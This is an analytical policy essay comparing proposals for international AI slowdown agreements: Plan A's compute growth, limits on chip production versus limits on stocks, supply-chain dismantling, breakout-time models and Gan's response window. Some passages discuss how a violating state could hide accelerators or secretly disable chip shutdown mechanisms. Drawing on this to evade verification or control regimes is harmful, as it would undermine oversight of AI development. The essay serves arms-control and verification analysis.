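Forethought compares the growing stock of accelerators to dry tinder. It worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved software then improves itself even faster. Plan A would pause just before this process began, but the accelerators built during the pause would make it much faster if the agreement collapsed.

Forethought takes its numbers from Plan A's supplements. Computing power would grow about fivefold a year from 2030, reaching roughly 100 times its 2030 level by the start of 2033. It would then slow down, but still grow another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so

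speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in computing power)

The last two columns below extend the calculation to chip plants, ignoring accelerators that wear out.

| Start of year | Computing power (2030 = 1) | Speed-up | A one-year explosion would take | Computing power made in the previous year (2030 stock = 1) | Time for plants to make the whole 2030 stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 | 25 times | About two weeks | 80 | About 5 days |
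| 2040 | 10,000 | About 600 times | Less than a day | 3,700 | Between 2 and 3 hours |

The last column shows why destroying data centres wouldn't be enough. In 2033, surviving plants could replace all the computing power that existed in 2030 in about five days. Even if that much were held in cold storage, the plants' output would soon make it irrelevant. The victim of a broken agreement would have to destroy the plants too. Forethought adds that it would also have to destroy the robots that could build new plants, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

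These growth rates are much faster than the chip industry has achieved recently. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year from 2030, as it did in 2025, it would be 27 times as high by 2033. An intelligence explosion would then be about ten times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take about five weeks. Plan A's higher figures probably require robots and very capable AI to speed up factory construction.

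Forethought doubts that governments could respond in time. Detecting a violation even a few days late might be too late, and the violator could copy its models to another site before its data centres were destroyed. It could also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips. Enforcement would be harder still if Europe caught up. Some of its data centres would be within China's reach and others within America's, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy part of Europe's computing power.

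Forethought is most concerned that a government would choose not to retaliate against a violation. The fear of retaliation that discourages a first strike under nuclear deterrence would here discourage enforcement, because a government that destroyed a violator's data centres would expect to lose its own. It would face enormous economic losses to stop a danger that its leaders might not fully believe in. Forethought notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied against export controls, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy. It suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval, but a false alarm could then be catastrophic.

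The strength of this objection depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion is very likely to be fatal anyway, making it faster changes little. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented one, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

### Limiting chips and letting software advance

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, which would ban new computing power and new chip plants at first and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that turned out to be less safe, governments could later allow more accelerators. Starting with hardware growth would be harder to reverse, because governments would have to persuade owners to give up extremely valuable data centres and plants.

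Forethought acknowledges that switching to hardware growth wouldn't be quick. A ban on new plants would also leave existing plants able to switch back from making phone chips to making accelerators within months, so Forethought's alternative would limit the potential for rapid expansion without eliminating it.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to Plan A says they prefer a similar approach, heavily restricting the supply of computing power instead of trying to stop algorithmic progress. They think this alone would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, but don't show how they reached that figure.

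Plan A's supporters have two main replies. The first is that software progress pushes developers towards methods like neuralese, while extra computing power lets them avoid such methods. Forethought agrees that this is a major advantage, but argues that people will eventually have to learn to make neuralese safe anyway, and that less capable, easily monitored AI could help them do so.

The second reply is that algorithms leak. Close monitoring makes it hard for a government with a secret data centre to get more accelerators, but the government can still use every published improvement in software. Forethought suggests countering this with better security and with algorithms that work well only on very large systems or on particular chips. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that few designs work with far less computing power than leading models use, which would limit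 what covert projects could do with leaked research.

But Plan A's growth in computing power could also help covert projects. Its supplement on covert projects gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. In 2033, that share would be half as much computing power as the entire world had in 2030. Inspectors would therefore have to account for a larger share of accelerators each year to keep the diverted amount from growing.

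The risk of collapse matters at least as much. Another Plan A supplement estimates a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within its first ten years. If that is right, Plan A has to allow for a good chance that governments will have to carry out their threat to destroy one another's data centres and plants. Forethought's alternative might be just as likely to fail politically, but far fewer accelerators would be available if it did.

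### Dismantling the supply chain

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (Krueger, 2026) proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Gwern argued earlier, in *Slowing Moore’s Law*, that worldwide regulation of chip plants could delay brain emulation (the simulation of a human brain on a computer) because the plants are few, expensive and vulnerable to governments.

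Krueger presents his proposal, published in April 2026, as a way to avoid choosing between mass surveillance and letting anyone build dangerous AI. He argues that if accelerators become cheaper and more widespread, governments will have to watch ever more people to keep control. His targets include TSMC's plants, ASML's EUV machines and the Zeiss optics inside them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay owners to hand in unregistered chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also monitor former chip engineers to make sure none secretly restarted the work.

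Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently. He describes the change as reversing a decade of progress in AI hardware. But he doesn't explain which plants would keep making chips for phones, cars and hospitals, and those plants would matter for a breakout. The 14 nm generation was already in use ten years ago, and a state with enough memory and electricity could use it for a breakout on the scale of 100,000 H100s.

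A reader made a more detailed proposal in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. China and America's allies would destroy:

- a large share of existing accelerators
- the chip plants
- the most advanced EUV machines
- the equipment that makes those machines

They would also disperse the engineering teams so that their shared knowledge was lost. The reader estimates that if the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the supply chain and training leading AI models again would take 10 to 20 years. Governments could use that time to revive the agreement.

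The ten-year estimate is a guess, but it seems plausible for matching today's output. Building just one leading-edge plant takes about two to four years, even when ASML is already making machines and experienced engineers are available. Without either, a state would have to recreate the EUV industry and build enough machines before it could equip its plants. It could save time by using older lithography machines, as SMIC does, unless those had been destroyed under the agreement too. It could probably make its first useful accelerators long before it matched today's output.

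The economic costs of dismantling would be huge. The reader first suggested that stock markets would fall at most about twice as far as under Plan A, since both would end hopes of very rapid growth from AI. One reply was that investors value growth ten years from now at more than half as much as growth today, so a century's delay would cost them far more than twice as much as a ten-year delay. The reader accepted this, but argued that investors wouldn't trust Plan A's pause to end on time. They now guess that Plan A would cause an initial crash 30 to 50 percent as large as dismantling would.

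The reader's main argument is that governments are better at controlling physical objects, such as accelerators, plants and EUV machines, than at judging which algorithms are dangerous. The reader doubts that regulation could slow progress in algorithms by more than half, because regulators would be overworked and countries would disagree about which techniques to ban. The narrow supply chain supports this argument, since EUV machines are few and easy to count, while a new training method may be hidden in a vague research paper.

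The AI Futures Project's side replied that dismantling might be at least as good as Plan A, but its main worry was hidden accelerators. A secret project with 100,000 of them could have an enormous lead in a world that had given up its accelerators, whereas it would matter little in Plan A because other countries would have vastly more. If the project's researchers improved their algorithms 10- to 100-fold over a decade, it might come close to automating AI research while everyone else was still negotiating.

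Finding that many accelerators wouldn't be hard at first, since hundreds of thousands already have no known owner. But the reader argues that most would break after about five years of use, and that a covert project couldn't replace them once the plants were gone. In the Plan A team's example, the project starts around 2030 and is still dangerous in 2040. To last that long, its owners would have to hide several times as many accelerators as they needed at any one time, or leave most of them switched off for years. The reader also puts the chance that spies would find such a project at over 70 percent, and expects that countries willing to blow up their own EUV machines would then bomb it.

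## Limits on production and limits on stocks compared

A state that had enough hidden accelerators when an agreement failed wouldn't need a chip plant, while a state with almost none would have to wait for a plant to make them. Whether limits on stocks or limits on production matter more therefore depends on how many accelerators the state has hidden, how much computing it wants, and how soon its plants could deliver.

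### Six ways of raising output

The table lists the estimates for each way of making more accelerators. The ceilings are rough, and each covers only one stage of production, so they can't be added together.

| Method | Delay | Growth afterwards | Ceiling per year | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching phone wafers to accelerators | 24 weeks with HBM in stock, 36 without | One jump | Logic for 28 million accelerators, but late-2025 HBM for only 9 million | Low, since phone makers might notice only two months before the first servers |
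| Converting a fifth of DRAM wafers to HBM | 8 months if stacking tools are ready, 23 if not | One jump | HBM for 10 million more accelerators | Moderate, since DRAM runs short 3–4 months before the first servers |
| Adding packaging lines | About 10 months if the state has no tools | Doubling in 9–13 months | 20 million accelerators at late-2026 capacity | High, with tools arriving 8–14 months ahead |
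| Restarting closed logic plants | 4–9 months if warm, 7–24 if cold, 19–48 if dismantled | One jump | Logic for 3.6 million accelerators per 50,000 wafers a month | Probably moderate, as staff and deliveries return |
| Building logic plants | 27–51 months | EUV machine output doubling in about 28 months | Logic for 6 million more accelerators from ASML's 2026 machines | High, 2–5 years ahead |
| Using older Chinese processes | About 8 months | HBM capacity more than tripling from 2026 to 2028 | 0.5 million H100-equivalents now, 12–18 million in 2030 at best | Low, with estimates of 2025 output differing fourfold |

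With any of these methods, turning a blank wafer into a working server takes at least about five months, and existing production lines matter far more than new ones in the first year.

Switching, converting or restarting lines raises output only once, while packaging can keep growing quickly for years. New logic plants add nothing at first but could set the limit on everything else after four or five years.

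Switching phone-chip lines to AI chips is the fastest way to expand production and among the hardest to detect. A state in a hurry would build new plants only as a last resort, and foreign satellites could watch those plants for years.

### A model of stocks and production

A simple model shows how the two kinds of limit interact. The number of accelerators a state can use t months after it decides to break out is

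usable accelerators = S × e^(−wt) + N(t)

The first term is the old stock, less wear. The second is new production, which is zero until month D and afterwards is

N(t) = (P ÷ g) × (e^(g(t − D)) − 1)

The symbols are:

- S, the stock when the agreement fails, in H100-equivalents
- w, the share of accelerators that fail each month
- D, the delay in months before new accelerators are running
- P, the monthly output when production starts, in H100-equivalents
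- g, the monthly growth rate of that output

Adding up the usable accelerators month by month gives the computing done so far, in H100-equivalent-months. The breakout time, T, is the month in which this total reaches a target, W:

S × (1 − e^(−wT)) ÷ w + (P ÷ g²) × (e^(gx) − 1 − gx) = W

Here x is T − D, the number of months new accelerators have been arriving. If T is less than D, the second term is zero.

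The model assumes that a state can add accelerators to a training run already under way and has enough electricity to run them all. It also leaves out wear on new accelerators. Including wear would add less than a month to most of the breakout times below and about two months to the longest, which is 40 months.

### How much a large training run needs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calculates that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. One H100 therefore does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, and

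accelerators needed = 10²⁷ ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁹ × 100) ≈ 117,000

for a run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is a thousand times the largest run the draft would allow. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the largest run at the start of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a twentieth as many.

The draft assumes that the chip performs 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak rate, which it describes as realistic but optimistic. At a quarter of the peak rate, the state would need 234,000 chips. Epoch AI's sales figures also count 8-bit operations, so the comparison is fair.

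By that comparison, 117,000 is very small. If 2026 sales grew as estimated earlier, companies will have bought about 56 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, 480 times as many. Figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) imply that about 44 million were already deployed in July, though that count may include sites under construction. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind alone had between 1 million and 2.5 million at the end of 2025.

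New production would also cover the need quickly if the plants were already making accelerators. By Voronoi's figures, all vendors together were selling about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a month in the last quarter of 2025. Supplying 117,000 would take about two and a half days at that rate, and little more than a day at the average rate estimated for 2026.

### When a production cap adds time

The next table gives breakout times for three targets, each ten times the one before, with a delay of either six or 24 months. A state would face a delay of roughly six months if it had HBM in stock and could switch a phone-chip plant to AI chips. A 24-month delay is plausible if an agreement had dismantled the plants but kept the buildings. In both cases, output starts at 300,000 H100-equivalents a month, about a tenth of the estimated world rate in 2026, and doubles every year. The old accelerators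 last five years on average.

| Stock at collapse | 10²⁷, 6-month delay | 10²⁷, 24-month delay | 10²⁸, 6-month delay | 10²⁸, 24-month delay | 10²⁹, 6-month delay | 10²⁹, 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 day | 1 day | 12 days | 12 days | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 100,000 | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 10.2 months | 27.2 months | 19.6 months | 37.4 months |
| 10,000 | 7.4 months | 25.1 months | 10.8 months | 28.7 months | 19.8 months | 37.8 months |
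| None | 7.6 months | 25.6 months | 10.8 months | 28.8 months | 19.9 months | 37.9 months |

With 10 million accelerators, the production delay makes no difference to any of the three targets. The one-day figure isn't realistic because nobody could spread a single run over that many chips, but even a tenth of them would finish the run in 12 days.

A stock slightly smaller than the state needs isn't much better for the agreement. With 100,000 accelerators instead of 117,000, the state would reach 10²⁷ operations in about four months rather than 100 days, still before any new accelerators arrived.

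As a rule of thumb, slower production adds no time if

S × D ≥ W

where D is the delay the state would have faced anyway. The target of 10²⁷ operations is about 384,000 H100-equivalent-months, so with a six-month delay the threshold is 64,000 accelerators, or about 67,000 after allowing for wear. Below that level, every cut in the stock makes the production limit more valuable. With 30,000 accelerators, lengthening the delay from six months to 24 adds about seven months. With none, it adds the full 18.

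A limit on either production or stocks alone would have added about three months to Iran's breakout time, and both together added over a year. By contrast, for a chip agreement aimed at 10²⁷ operations, a production limit alone would add nothing. A stock cap of 10,000 accelerators would raise breakout time from a day to seven months, and a production limit could then raise it to two years.

A yearly production quota like the one in MIRI's draft keeps S from growing but leaves D and P almost unchanged if the plants stay in working order. In this model, it therefore works mainly as a slow-acting limit on stocks. Only limits on the plants and their equipment change D and P.

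For small targets, lengthening the delay strengthens an agreement more than reducing plant capacity does. If a state with no stock and a six-month delay could make only 30,000 H100-equivalents a month instead of 300,000, it would reach 10²⁷ operations after 10.8 months instead of 7.6. Reaching 10²⁹ would take it 40 months instead of 20. Closing nine-tenths of the packaging or HBM lines would therefore slow a long programme a great deal but do little to prevent one quick training run.

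### A race with no finish line

A race might also continue past any single training run. Suppose one state has 10 million accelerators and no plants, while its rival has no accelerators but can start the production described above after six months. The rival would have more accelerators running after about 22 months, even allowing for wear on the new ones, and would have done more total computing after a little over three years.

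The first state would still have more computing power for nearly two years, and it might do something decisive in that time. If it couldn't, its stock would matter less and less. A government that expects a short race should therefore worry most about its rival's accelerators, but if it expects the race to last several years, it has to worry about the plants as well.

### How long accelerators last

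Little public evidence shows how long modern accelerators last. *GATE* sets its loss rate at 0.3 a year, based on a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan's 18,688 graphics processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, but some failed unusually early, and many of the replacements installed in 2017 lasted more than three years. So a rate of 0.3 may be too high for good hardware. The rate of 0.2 used above corresponds to an average life of five years.

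Most interruptions to a training run don't destroy a chip. *GATE* counts failed processors, while *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that connects accelerators, considers failed network links. Even if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have its first link failure in less than half an hour. Engineers can replace a cable or restart the job, so these failures slow a breakout without reducing the stock of chips.

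A state would also need spare chips. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed two and a half years of errors on Nvidia's A40, A100 and H100 chips and projected that large systems need 5 to 20 percent more chips than the work itself requires. That would raise the number needed for 10²⁷ operations from 117,000 to between 123,000 and 140,000.

Newly introduced accelerators may be less reliable than old ones. *SIGMA* (2025) reports frequent disruptions in training on such hardware, and one six-hour recovery of a 2,048-accelerator job could waste over 12,000 accelerator-hours. A state that restarted production of a proven design would probably have fewer problems than one that introduced a new design, but the first months of production might still deliver less useful computing than the model assumes.

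### What happens over a long agreement

If an agreement stopped all production, the existing chips would gradually fail. The table starts from 56 million H100-equivalents worldwide. It also shows the stock of a country that starts with a tenth of them, which is about the share that has gone to China since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Years without production | World, losing 0.2 a year | World, losing 0.3 a year | Country with a tenth, losing 0.2 a year | Country with a tenth, losing 0.3 a year |
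|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 million | 56 million | 5.6 million | 5.6 million |
| 5 | 21 million | 12 million | 2.1 million | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 7.6 million | 2.8 million | 760,000 | 280,000 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 140,000 | 100,000 | 14,000 |

On these assumptions, the country with a tenth of the world's accelerators would still be able to do the 10²⁷ run with its existing stock for 13 to 19 years. The speed of its plants would affect how quickly it could do the run only after that. For larger targets, plant speed would matter sooner. The calculation assumes that old accelerators fail at the same rate as young ones. If most wore out at around five years, as in the previous section's replacement schedule, the stock would disappear much faster. If owners kept accelerators switched off, the stock would probably last longer.

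Old accelerators now lose importance mainly because companies keep buying new ones. Epoch AI found that when the total computing power of Nvidia chips grew 2.3-fold a year, older generations usually provided less than half of it about four years after their introduction. A cap would end this effect because there would be too few new accelerators to outnumber the old ones.

An agreement that allowed replacements would leave a state with both a large stock of accelerators and working plants. Production would matter more than stocks only if the agreement barred states from replacing worn-out accelerators or required them to destroy the ones they had.

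Better algorithms could cancel the benefit of chips wearing out. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, after five years about 480 accelerators could do what 117,000 can do now. Even a strict stock cap would then be too high, and a production cap would add no time. Relying on production limits in a long agreement therefore makes sense only if research is held back too, which the MIRI draft tries to do.

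### Gan's shrinking response window

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyses what happens if computing power keeps growing while two countries pause AI development. In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work, its speed would be

speed = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the difference between the two countries' AI capabilities, and δ (delta) is the share of it that the follower can close each month by learning from the leader's work. This second term shrinks as the gap narrows, so Gan estimates that the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

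Gan's "response window" is the time the leader has to detect the violation and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. During an honest pause, neither country's AI improves, but both countries' computing power grows. A follower that started cheating later would have more accelerators for its own research, so it would catch up sooner. The window falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

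A shorter window makes monitoring more expensive, because inspectors have to find a violation sooner for the threat of a response to deter it. In Gan's main example, the countries stop paying for enough monitoring once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9.

These results depend heavily on assumptions:

- Computing power doubles every six months.
- Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its speed.
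- The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements.
- The leader can restart its programme immediately after detecting a violation.
- Gan chose the values that each country places on cooperating, cheating and racing.

Actual growth has been slower than the fourfold a year implied by Gan's six-month doubling. Emberson reports 3.3-fold growth a year from 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), and Li reports 2.6-fold growth for a more recent year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

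The table shows how the window would change at different growth rates. Only the first row is Gan's; the others are inferred from the same equation, with Gan's other fitted values unchanged. The last row represents an agreement under which accelerators aren't replaced as they fail.

| Computing power during the pause | Window at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
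| Grows fourfold a year | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months | Gan |
| Grows 2.6-fold a year | About 13 months | About 10 months | About 8 months | Inference |
| Doesn't grow | About 15 months | About 15 months | About 15 months | Inference |
| Falls 18 percent a year | About 16 months | About 17 months | About 17 months | Inference |

With zero growth, the window would stay the same however long the pause lasted. With 2.6-fold growth, it would fall below Gan's critical level in about month 29. Gan calculated one intermediate case, in which halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial window from 12 to 13.3 months.

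This is a good argument for stopping the growth of stocks, which a quota on new accelerators could do. It is weaker evidence for closing plants, because the model doesn't distinguish between accelerators a country has and those it could make. The 15-month figure also assumes that no new accelerators arrive during the breakout. If the follower's plants could switch over in six months, its computing power would start to grow again long before month 15, and the window would be shorter.

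The window would be shorter still between close rivals. Gan estimates that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. However, Gan counts the follower as successful once it overtakes the paused leader, even though in the model's main example the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first after its planned restart. The model assumes, but does not show, that a temporary lead would be decisive.

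### Power and data centres

New accelerators also need data centres. Assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and operation, Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were running only about 16 million. A state without data centres ready could therefore wait eight or nine months for its first new computing power instead of six. Accelerators already installed in a declared data centre would avoid this delay, which is another advantage of breaking out with existing stock.

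A cluster of 117,000 H100s would use about 160 megawatts, including networking and cooling, at the rate assumed earlier. Many existing data centres could supply that. But in the example with no stock and a six-month delay, the state finishes in 7.6 months partly because it has nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents running by then. If it had power for only 117,000, it would take about nine and a half months.

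For larger targets, power could be as much of a problem as chips. In the same example, reaching 10²⁹ operations in 20 months would require about 6.4 million H100-equivalents by the end. These would use about nine gigawatts if they were H100s, or roughly half that if they were Blackwells. A large country generates far more electricity than this, but it would still have to build the data centres and connect them to the grid. An agreement could slow a long breakout by limiting new data centres, though the country could still put new chips in old ones whose accelerators had worn out or been removed by inspectors.

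### Do production limits give more warning?

A long breakout gives other states more time only if they notice it. The table gives estimated warning times for the 10²⁷ target. The production examples assume the state starts with no accelerators, and the first two use the six-month delay.

| Type of breakout | Breakout time | Likely first sign | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117,000 accelerators in a declared data centre | 100 days | The state expels the inspectors | About 100 days |
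| 117,000 hidden accelerators | 100 days | Power use, heat or a whistleblower, if anything | 0–100 days |
| Phone-chip plant switched, with inspectors inside | 7.6 months | Inspectors see the new wafers within days | About 7.5 months |
| Phone-chip plant switched, without inspectors | 7.6 months | Phone makers run short two months before the first servers | About 3.6 months |
| Dismantled plant refitted over 24 months | 25.6 months | Toolmakers report orders, or foreign intelligence sees deliveries | 9–25 months |

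If a state switched a phone-chip plant to AI chips with no inspectors there, other states would get about 3.6 months of warning, only slightly more than the 100 days they would get from a breakout at a declared data centre. The state would take more than twice as long to reach its target as with a data-centre breakout, but most of the extra time would pass before anyone noticed. For other states to get that time as warning, an agreement must either put inspectors in phone-chip plants or close so many memory and packaging lines that a state would need new tools, whose delivery others could see.

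Limits on production would probably give more warning than limits on stocks, mainly because stocks are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret plant would be easier to find than a secret data centre large enough for the same violation. Their review reports that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. In its draft, MIRI similarly considers sites with 100,000 accelerators easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy, but is unsure about those with 1,000. A state could put 117,000 accelerators in a dozen sites too small for satellites to find reliably, though training one model across all of them would be harder than in one place.

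The existing accelerators with no known owner could together be enough for the 10²⁷ run, though perhaps few of them belong to secret government projects. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile more, and that some may refuse to let inspectors count accelerators at military sites. Barnett considers tracking new production "considerably easier" than tracking chips already sold.

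Nuclear inspections suggest that hidden stocks needn't defeat an agreement. The early inspection system often missed undeclared sites, but Baker found no known major failures in the strongest later systems. Those systems gave inspectors more power to investigate suspicious places and combined inspections with national intelligence.

Control over production would also make the search for hidden stocks easier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new accelerator went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when a state joined the agreement. Any stock they missed could not grow, and it would shrink as chips failed. If production went unmonitored, a secret project could replace its failed chips and add more, so inspectors would have to repeat the search for as long as the agreement lasted.
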